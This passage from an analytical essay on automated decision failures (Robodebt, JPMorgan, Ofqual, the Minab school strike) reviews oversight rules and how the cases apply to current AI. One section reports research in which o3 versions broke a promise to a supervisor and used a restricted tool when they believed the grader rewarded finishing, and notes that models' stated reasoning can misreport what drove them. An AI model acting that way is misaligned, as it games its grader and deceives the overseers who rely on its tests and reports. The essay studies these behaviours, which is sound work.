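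Six cases can't prove any of this, and the dates are not strictly comparable. Australia's royal commission obtained more than 958,000 documents, so it was likely to find an early warning if one existed. An equally thorough search of Ofqual's files might find an earlier warning and make its figure much longer than four days. Reversing the exam grades also cost the government little, whereas ending Robodebt meant giving up expected revenue. The table also leaves out tools that nobody has corrected yet.

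### Was the tool a pretext?

Before the courts had ruled on Robodebt, Paul Henman, a sociologist at the University of Queensland, argued that the scheme was political from the start but "clothed in technical efficiency and objectivity". He saw the technology as a "guise" for changing the principles on which the welfare agency worked, including the principle that the agency had to prove a debt. His account differs from all the explanations above, in which organisations relied on a tool and failed to see, or to act on, its faults.

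The royal commission's later findings strengthen his case. According to its overview, making averaging lawful would have required Parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. Parliament and the public would certainly have resisted. On this reading, the program let the government collect money under a rule it could not easily have passed. The University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021) quotes Peter Whiteford, who judged the fiasco "intentional", and the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel, who said the technology worked well but was "asked to do something daft".

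There is also a good case for error. Vaughan began her work on Challenger suspecting bad motives but changed her mind after reading the documents, which is a warning against inferring such motives from a bad outcome. Holmes found dishonesty and collusion in Robodebt, but also haste and remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal. That indifference is hard to classify as either error or bad motive. The anti-corruption commission's findings were also mixed, as it cleared four of the six people it investigated.

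Some of the disagreement comes from confusing what officials knew about the law with what they knew about the errors. Officials who hid the averaging probably knew that it was legally doubtful, but they may not have known how many of the debts would be false. The published findings are much clearer about the law than about whether officials knew this.

Evidence about timing would help to distinguish between the readings. If people had settled on the answer before the tool produced anything, the tool was probably a pretext. One example is the Army Corps's $50 million study of whether larger locks on the upper Mississippi would pay for themselves. Environmental Defense's *Army Corps Cooks Books* cites an affidavit and other documents as evidence that senior officers meant to call the project justified whatever their economists found. The Army's Inspector General later found that top officials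 had encouraged planners to manipulate the study, according to Environmental Defense's *Investigation Of Army Corps Finds System-wide Abuses, Industry Bias*. Critics could still check a manipulated number, however. PEER's *National Academies of Science Rips Corps Upper Mississippi Plan* reports that the National Academies reviewed the Corps's planning for the project three times, and that each review was negative.

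It would also help to know how people treated unwelcome results. JPMorgan's managers readily accepted the model that lowered their reported risk and dismissed the one that showed a huge potential loss. That looks like a pretext, but people who honestly trust a tool also tend to check bad news more closely than good news. Avoiding a test of the tool is stronger evidence of a pretext. The department had already received advice that it would probably lose in court when it dropped Masterton's debt and went on using averages against other people.

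In New York, the models mostly affected which fire stations closed rather than whether any did. With Robodebt, by contrast, officers working at the old rate of 20,000 files a year would have needed about 43 years to review 866,857 cases. The government could not have promised savings on that scale without the automated averaging, even if it had decided on the savings first and the talk of efficiency was only a cover.

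## Rules written after the failures

Governments and supervisors have written many rules for tools like these. Some control the model before anyone relies on it, some control the decisions people make with it, and others help people contest decisions that affect them. Most describe sensible practice, but there is much less evidence that organisations follow them, and several leave out the simple tools that caused much of the harm.

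### Controls on the model

American bank supervisors had written down most of the right checks nine months before JPMorgan adopted its new value-at-risk model. Bankers know the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) as SR 11-7. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) It covers both models that are wrong and sound models that people use for the wrong purpose, and it divides the work as follows:

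- The business unit that owns a model makes sure that staff develop and use it properly, and reports any changes to it.
- People with no stake in the result test the model before use. If they find serious faults, the bank should restrict or reject it.
- The bank keeps an inventory of its models, with the purpose of each and any limits on its use.
- Once a model is in use, the bank compares its outputs with what happened, studies why people override it, and reviews it at least once a year.

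The supervisors called the independent criticism "effective challenge" and said it required incentives, competence and influence. The JPMorgan researchers who warned of a $6.3 billion loss had no influence, because the traders' managers could ignore them. The supervisors also noted that people seldom question a result that benefits them, and may discount a model they consider too conservative. JPMorgan's managers did not question their halved risk figure, and NASA's engineers discounted Crater because they thought it too conservative.

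The supervisors' guidance had singled out spreadsheets as especially prone to model risk. Under that guidance, JPMorgan should have tested the old and new models side by side against actual results, and kept the new one under tight limits until it fixed the known faults. The bank did little testing and never finished the repairs. In January 2013 the OCC ordered the bank to improve its controls, including how it developed models.

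So the guidance called for the right checks, but the bank did not carry them out. The guidance may still have prevented other losses, but outsiders can't tell how many because banks rarely announce that their reviewers have rejected a model.

In April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and the practice of comparing outputs with outcomes, but drops the yearly review. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

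The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It would still cover JPMorgan's risk model, but the guidance no longer includes the warning about spreadsheets. A bank that used simple division to average its customers' yearly pay, as Robodebt did, could probably treat the program as outside the guidance. Some exemption is reasonable, because it would be excessive to have mathematicians approve every sum. But the damage a tool can do depends on the decision it is used for, however simple the arithmetic.

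The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The supervisors let banks choose their own controls for these and planned to ask the industry for information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's model-risk rules for banks, by contrast, cover every model that informs a business decision, including AI, and that Canada's new rules will also cover AI from May 2027.

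In response to the failed West Coast rail competition, Britain's Treasury ordered a review of government models, and the review's recommendations led to a handbook for government analysts in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), assigns four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may fill several roles on a quick job, but the analyst can never be the assurer.

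The handbook also distinguishes verification, checking that the analysis meets its specification, from validation, checking that it suits its intended use. The rail model would have failed validation before anyone found the mistake about prices, because officials knew it was not designed to set the size of loans. The handbook would also have required a named commissioner to accept the model for that purpose, whereas the analysts who built it thought their job was only to supply it.

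There is better evidence on this guidance than on the American rules because auditors examined how departments followed it. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) found 962 models that departments had listed as critical to their work. Departments had improved their procedures, but in the auditors' case studies the checker usually worked in the same team as the analyst. In one department's accounts, the auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody independent had checked. The department corrected both before publication. No single body was responsible for ensuring that departments followed the guidance.

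Outsiders could rarely check the models. The auditors sampled 75 and found no public information about 45 of them. The UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) then told departments to publish a list of critical models at least once a year.

The audit suggests that independent checking finds large errors, but that a handbook alone doesn't ensure that anyone does the checking. Checks can also fail. The 2025 edition describes an error in the 2024–25 allocations for English schools that the education department's quality assurance missed.

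### Controls on the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. People keep some protection under all three exceptions. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let them reach a human being, give their side and contest the result.

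The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an organisation can have a clerk approve whatever the program recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, calling the weights a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

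The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not owe an explanation under Article 22, while the bank would owe one but did not know how the score worked.

The ruling makes it harder to escape the law by adding a person at the end of an automated process. It leaves open how much reliance on a score is too much. If a bank's staff refuse 98 percent of applicants with low scores, they may be following the score, or they may be looking at other evidence that usually agrees with it. To tell which, a regulator would have to examine cases where the score and the other evidence conflict. There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether the ruling has reduced the number of wrong refusals.

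Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

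None of this has yet been tested in practice. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

The duty to make people aware of automation bias may also fall on the wrong party. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that it falls on the supplier, although much automation bias comes from conditions the supplier doesn't control, such as workload. The experiments on reviewers partly support them, since training about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other.

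Like the new American guidance, the Act leaves out many simple tools. Its preamble says that the definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Dutch childcare model would probably count as AI because it learned from past applications, but Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS probably would not.

Australia has focused on whether a program has legal authority to decide. In 2023 the Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, but promised only to consider a new law and an auditing body. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making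 Reform* (2025).

Meanwhile, Parliament has authorised automated decisions one law at a time. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Use of automated decision making by government*, counted 46 instances. Some contain detailed safeguards, while others only grant permission. Government drafters now follow a stricter rule, set out in the OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). If a program will make an administrative decision under legislation, the legislation must expressly allow it.

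That brings the question before Parliament, a step Robodebt's planners avoided. But drafters depend on departments to describe a program truthfully, and permission can make a bad tool lawful without improving it. Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised a bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme for allowing automated decisions in a sensitive area with few safeguards.

In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney tried to get the government to act sooner with her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would create a mandatory framework for federal agencies, including transparency, human oversight and rights of review. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on Chaney's website, reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on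 its own version.

Agencies are already automating decisions before the framework is in place. Since November 2025 a program has used data collected by human assessors to decide how much funding older Australians qualify for. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman is investigating complaints about the program. The Ombudsman may get better answers than in 2017, when a senior official gave misleading ones about Robodebt. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes a bill that requires officials to assist investigators and makes it an offence to withhold reasonable help, except where access would put the security of records at unacceptable risk.

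### Does a human check legitimise a bad tool?

Many of these rules rely on a person to catch the tool's mistakes. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks this can leave people worse off. Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. All of them depend on reviewers being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, and Green argues from experiments that people cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, and explanations don't dependably help.

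The second half of the argument is that the policies let government agencies adopt programs they could never defend without an official signing off on each case. The official's approval makes a program seem safe without making it safe. If the program fails, the official may take the blame instead of the agency that bought it or the company that sold it, so the policies can create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

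Green would require an agency, before it adopts a tool, to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject the tool.

Green probably overstates how incapable reviewers are. Doctors did better when they were warned which answers to doubt, and the NORAD officers rejected false alarms by calling the sensor stations. In Michigan, fraud findings were wrong less often when a person was involved, and the human check may well have removed some errors. But this does not answer the complaint about legitimacy, because a check that leaves 44 percent of fraud findings false may be just good enough to keep a terrible system running.

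Most of the replies accept much of the evidence but disagree about the remedy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that correcting errors is only one of several jobs a person in the loop might do. A person can also treat someone with dignity, be answerable for the result, or slow a process down, which would have mattered a great deal in Robodebt. They want lawmakers to say which job the person is there to do and to equip people for it.

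*Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes rules that assume overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, such as making them justify their decisions and having others supervise them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an overseer needs: power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and the right intentions. A law can fairly easily require the first two, but the others depend on workload, pay and what happens to people who object.

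Green's remedy relies on the agency to describe the tool accurately, but Robodebt's planners gave Cabinet a false account of theirs. A review before adoption would need someone who could test the program as well as read the proposal.

### Controls on contest

Someone who wants to overturn a wrong decision needs to know about it, see how the agency reached it, get evidence to test it, and have somewhere to appeal. The cases failed on different requirements. Robodebt's notices left out the calculation, Idaho kept its formula secret, and Ofqual published its formula but did not let pupils appeal on the merits of their results. In Britain, the presumption that computers are reliable still makes software evidence hard to challenge in court.

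Stewart argues that lawmakers have focused on explanations and neglected evidence. A person told they were refused credit because of high debts still can't check whether the lender had the right figures, or whether it approved others with the same debts.

European law has moved a little in this direction. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of an Austrian who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually used. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

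Stewart proposes letting people test the tools used to judge them. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the tool. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their own data and see how the score changed. In Stewart's example, an employer's program rejects a 58-year-old who scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and scores 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but the program's code would stay secret.

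This is supported by 168 legal challenges, in which people with evidence nearly always won and people without it nearly always lost. Stewart searched legal databases for the years 2012 to 2025, read about 800 initial results, and added cases from regulators, journalists, academic surveys and campaign groups. A case qualified if an algorithm played a material part in harming someone, that person formally challenged it, and enough records existed to classify the case. A win meant a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

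Explanations made no visible difference to whether challengers won. About 94 percent of challengers with evidence won, whether the organisation had given them a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who got a detailed explanation but had no evidence lost. Eight challenges failed despite evidence, six of them against online platforms, which an American law, Section 230, protects from many claims.

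Besides the problem of which cases people bring, the way Stewart classified them probably exaggerates the gap. In unclear cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. People with specific claims are more likely to win whatever their access. Stewart also classified every case alone. When Stewart rechecked 50 cases two weeks later, the answer on access was the same in 47, but this shows only that one person was consistent. The totals also vary slightly, with 10 failures without evidence in one count and 12 in another.

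The right to test a tool would expose some faults but not others. A Robodebt recipient could have entered the same yearly pay twice, once spread over 12 months and once earned entirely before claiming, and seen that the alleged debt did not change. That would have shown that the program ignored when people earned their money. But to find a duplicate entry that Horizon had made years earlier, a sub-postmaster's defence needed Fujitsu's error logs, because changing the inputs would not have revealed it.

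### Where Robodebt could have stopped

Robodebt passed through several points at which one of these controls might have caught it.

| Step | What happened | Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet proposal, early 2015 | Officials left out the averaging | Express legal authority | Stops the scheme before launch, if officials describe it truthfully |
| Pilots, 2015 | Nobody properly evaluated them | Independent test against real payslips | Exposes false debts before the mass letters |
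| Debt decisions, from 2016 | The program used the average when people could not document their pay | An officer must find evidence of pay for each fortnight | Prevents most false debts, but the department cannot send 20,000 letters a week |
| Debt notices | The calculation was missing | Notice and reasons | Helps people who reply and still have records |
| Appeals, from 2017 | A tribunal member rejected averaging, and the department carried on | A duty to apply rulings to similar cases | Ends the scheme more than two years earlier |

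Of these, the test during the pilots would have taken the least work. If only 5 percent of the debts based on averaging were false, which is almost certainly too low, a random sample of 100 would have had about a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one false debt, and would have contained five on average. At half an hour a file, checking the sample would have taken 50 hours, a tiny fraction of the work of checking every letter once the scheme was running. Getting old pay records from employers would have added some delay, but the department already had the power to demand them.

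A test like that would have shown officials how many people they were about to accuse wrongly, which the 2014 legal advice did not. It might not have changed their minds, because they had already set that advice aside. The result could have stopped the scheme only if someone outside the department had seen it and had the power to refuse the launch. SR 11-7 gives that power to a bank's own control staff, but JPMorgan's reviewers approved a model they knew was faulty.

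The last row of the table describes something that happened. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. An appeal by the department would have tested the question in a more public forum, but the department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The person who had challenged the debt no longer owed it, but the department kept sending letters to other people.

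## How far the cases apply to today's AI

Robodebt's program could not have applied Terry Carney's ruling to the next person's file because, unlike current AI models, it could not read either one. Most current models are large language models, which learn patterns from enormous collections of text and images and then practise tasks that a grader scores. Because they work so differently from a formula or a rule-based program, some of the old failures should become rarer, while others may take a new form.

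### Context a model can read

Income averaging went wrong because the program worked from a yearly total. A current model with access to the whole file could identify that a job ended in December and the benefit started in January, and could request a record of each fortnight's pay from the employer. This would probably cost far less than having an officer do it, so an agency would have less reason to skip the check.

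This failure should therefore become less common, provided the agency gives the model the file and lets it ask questions. But a better program alone would not have made Australia's department use the income evidence it sometimes already had.

The model also has to notice the odd fact. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions of kinds that earlier models got wrong. One of the 18, Claude Fable 5.2, sorted the wrong answers. It classed 8 percent of them as answers to a familiar version of the question, such as the textbook solution to a riddle with one condition changed. A benefits file with one unusual fact poses a similar problem.

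The models also seldom avoided a definite answer, doing so in only 4 percent of their wrong responses. Doubts or alternatives appeared in 39 percent of wrong responses from Anthropic's models, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count doubts in correct responses, so their figures don't show whether a model's doubt is a useful warning. The models had no tools and could not consult anyone, so they might do better with a real file.

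Even a very good model would make many mistakes at Robodebt's scale. If it wrongly accused someone in one file out of 200, it would make about 4,300 false accusations across the 866,857 files. That is a hundredth of the 433,000 people whom the government billed unlawfully, but each person accused would still need a way to contest the debt.

### Limits that nobody can list

Crater's limits fitted into a short table of sizes, speeds and tile types. Nobody can write such a table for a general model, because its input can be almost anything that people write or photograph. Developers rely on test scores instead, but a single score can leave out a lot about how the model performs on different kinds of input.

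Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and put each question to each model six times. They then calculated how likely a model was to get a whole family right on four tries at every question, or 16 tries in all. If a model answers a question correctly on *c* of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked from the six are all correct is

*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3).

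With five correct answers out of six, this is 120/360, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. A model that makes one mistake in 24 tries at a family is therefore 96 percent accurate but has a reliability score of only 33 percent. The last column below shows what the reliability score would be if every try were independent and had a chance of success equal to the model's average accuracy.

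| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models beat the last column because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9 percent of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5 percent right all four times, so it nearly always repeated its mistakes. Someone who checked a wrong answer by asking again would usually get the same answer, and might take that as confirmation.

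A model's success on one case also gives only limited assurance that it will succeed on a similar one. Among the 12 best models, most of the four-question families with any mistakes had them on just one question. An engineer could look up the range over which Crater had been tested, but a general model's limits tend to be isolated failures scattered among many cases it handles well.

Models from different companies often have the same weaknesses. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. A second opinion from another company's model may therefore give less protection than it seems to, just as mortgage securities drawn from 100 pools were less diversified than they seemed because all the pools depended on house prices.

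These results don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so an agency with typed pay records should have less trouble than one with photographs of payslips. The comparison with people is also incomplete. Volunteers answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they could get all four versions right every time.

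### Pleasing the grader

In Vietnam, the people who reported the body count distorted it by cheating, whereas a trained model can itself be the source of the distortion. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can learn to score well without doing what they want.

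A model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed.

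*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes tests on an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without that tool. The paper reports how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
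|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate even before it saw any of the documents. Persuading it that the grader valued honesty made it mostly honest, but its honesty then depended on that belief, which could change when nobody was grading.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and o3 is now an old model, so the percentages do not describe the products people use. But they show that the pressure Campbell described can affect a tool itself. That makes testing a tool before relying on it a weaker safeguard. Crater would have given the same answer whether or not anyone was checking it, but a model that seeks its grader's approval may do well on a test for reasons that don't carry over to real work.

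### Explanations that may not be the cause

Anyone who had Robodebt's rule could repeat the division and see where a debt came from. A language model can explain its decision clearly, but the explanation is another output and may not describe what produced the decision. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief, and that its stated reasoning often fails to match what it does. Kelly and colleagues found a simpler mismatch in 42 of 132 cases, mostly from small models, where the model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In those 42, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different answer.

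The skin disease trial suggested that support for a wrong answer can be persuasive, so a reviewer who reads only the explanation may approve a decision for reasons that played no part in producing it. Changing the input is a better way to test what caused the decision. If the explanation for a refused loan is high debt, a reviewer can lower the debt in the file and see whether the model's answer changes. Højmark and colleagues used the same logic when they changed the belief and watched the behaviour, and Stewart's proposal to let people submit altered versions of their own data also relies on it.

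Kelly and colleagues found that people and models tend to struggle with different tasks. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest for people and the hardest for models, while logical deduction was the reverse. A human reviewer who looks at the original photograph could therefore catch mistakes that another model would repeat.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

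The campaign used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield and suggests how to strike each target. It helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

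*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that is the source of much of what outsiders know about Maven's part. American databases listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old listing went into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day.

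Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated records or contradictions. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed.

Both accounts could be true. The students in the flight simulator missed events when their aid gave no warning, but that aid was designed to give warnings. Some of Maven's users seem to have been reassured when the software gave no warning, even though nobody had built it to give one. If so, the software worked as designed, but people relied on it for something else, as British officials did with the rail franchise model.

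Albergotti (2026) argues the opposite in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Human analysts had failed to update the listing, and an AI system might have caught the mistake with an internet search, since the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Later events partly support this. Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. But no one has published a test showing how often such a check would succeed. The Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, but those figures are old and concern a different task.

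Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the launch. Checking each of 1,000 targets for half an hour would have taken that one person more than twelve weeks. However, the speed of the campaign doesn't fully excuse the error, because the building had been on a target list for years and someone could have checked it before the war.

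The Pentagon's findings would show what Maven displayed about the site, who approved it and how long they looked. They might also settle whether a language model handled the file, since Maven uses models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. The findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand in July, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. Until it does, the claim of over-reliance rests on officials' descriptions of them.

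In conclusions published in September, a United Nations inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking without doing everything feasible to verify the target. Because that finding concerns the duty to check, it does not depend on how much of the error came from software.

### What the history supports

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They add that most programs that predict people's behaviour for high-stakes decisions use simple statistical methods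 that are decades old.

The earlier cases support Narayanan and Kapoor on control. Checking a random sample of payslips would have exposed Robodebt, and counting rows would have revealed the missing Covid-19 cases. Neither check required a theory of machine intelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and their account of history is too reassuring on this point. Robodebt went from pilots to 20,000 letters a week in little more than a year. An agency can move quickly when the people it might harm cannot easily refuse or sue, whereas a hospital that buys a bad tool may face lawsuits from its patients.

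In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and a co-author describe AI as a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies. All three manage complexity by reducing it to a simple summary, such as a price, a census category or a hamlet's grade. Farrell and his co-author warn that a model trained to perform well on average loses accuracy in rare situations, and may give no sign that it is in one. This kind of inaccuracy harmed Australia's casual workers and England's brilliant pupils at weak schools.

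The essay overreaches when it calls language models "no more than coarse-grainings" (simplified summaries) of the text they learned from. That description fits poorly with the AI-assisted, computer-checked progress that Kelly and colleagues cite on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It also leaves out the behaviour that Højmark and colleagues measured, in which models, unlike a census form, produce different answers depending on who will mark them.

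In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They fear that as AI takes over these roles, ordinary people could gradually lose their influence, without machines rebelling or anyone choosing the outcome.

The history supports part of this. Robodebt removed the officers who would have questioned a debt, New York's fire department lost the people who understood its model, and Central Command's civilian-harm team almost disappeared, so each lost people who might have objected. But power in these cases moved from some people to others, usually from claimants to officials, and people eventually forced a correction through courts, newspapers and protests. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that those corrections worked because citizens still had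 leverage, which they expect AI to erode. The cases can't settle that disagreement, because none of the tools could replace most of the people in an economy.

### The cost of refusing a better judge

Rejecting a good tool also harms people, though no inquiry investigates that harm. Suppose doctors miss a cancer in 6 of every 1,000 scans and an AI model misses 4. A health service that reads 500,000 scans a year would miss 1,000 more cancers if it waited another year to adopt the model. Albergotti makes a similar argument about self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Even so, one accident ended Uber's program and another ended Cruise's robotaxi service in San Francisco.

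Meehl's evidence strongly supports this view where people measure the outcomes and compare the tool with its human alternative on the same cases, but it does not extend to decisions where nobody has done so. It can also mislead when a better tool leads people to make more decisions. If AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong building but tripled the number of strikes, the number of wrong buildings hit would rise by 50 percent. Albergotti himself warns that automation could make deadly errors on a large scale.

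In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much to hand over to AI, as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Some people at Anthropic reportedly thought that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans. Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

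Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. For those tasks, he thought giving AI more freedom was often desirable and said it "will save a lot of lives" (quoted by Ya Libnan). According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he also accused his rivals of relying on slogans, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject. Amodei and Suleyman both lead businesses that sell AI, so each has a commercial reason to make his version of control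 sound sufficient.

Amodei's distinction is useful and resembles Denver's division of work between policymakers and ballistics experts, but a task can turn into government without anyone announcing it. Calculating a debt looked like a task, yet Robodebt's calculation in effect shifted the burden of proof. Wang and Altman's insistence on human control has a different weakness, which is that it does not specify what the humans must be able to do. Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when a person had taken part in them.
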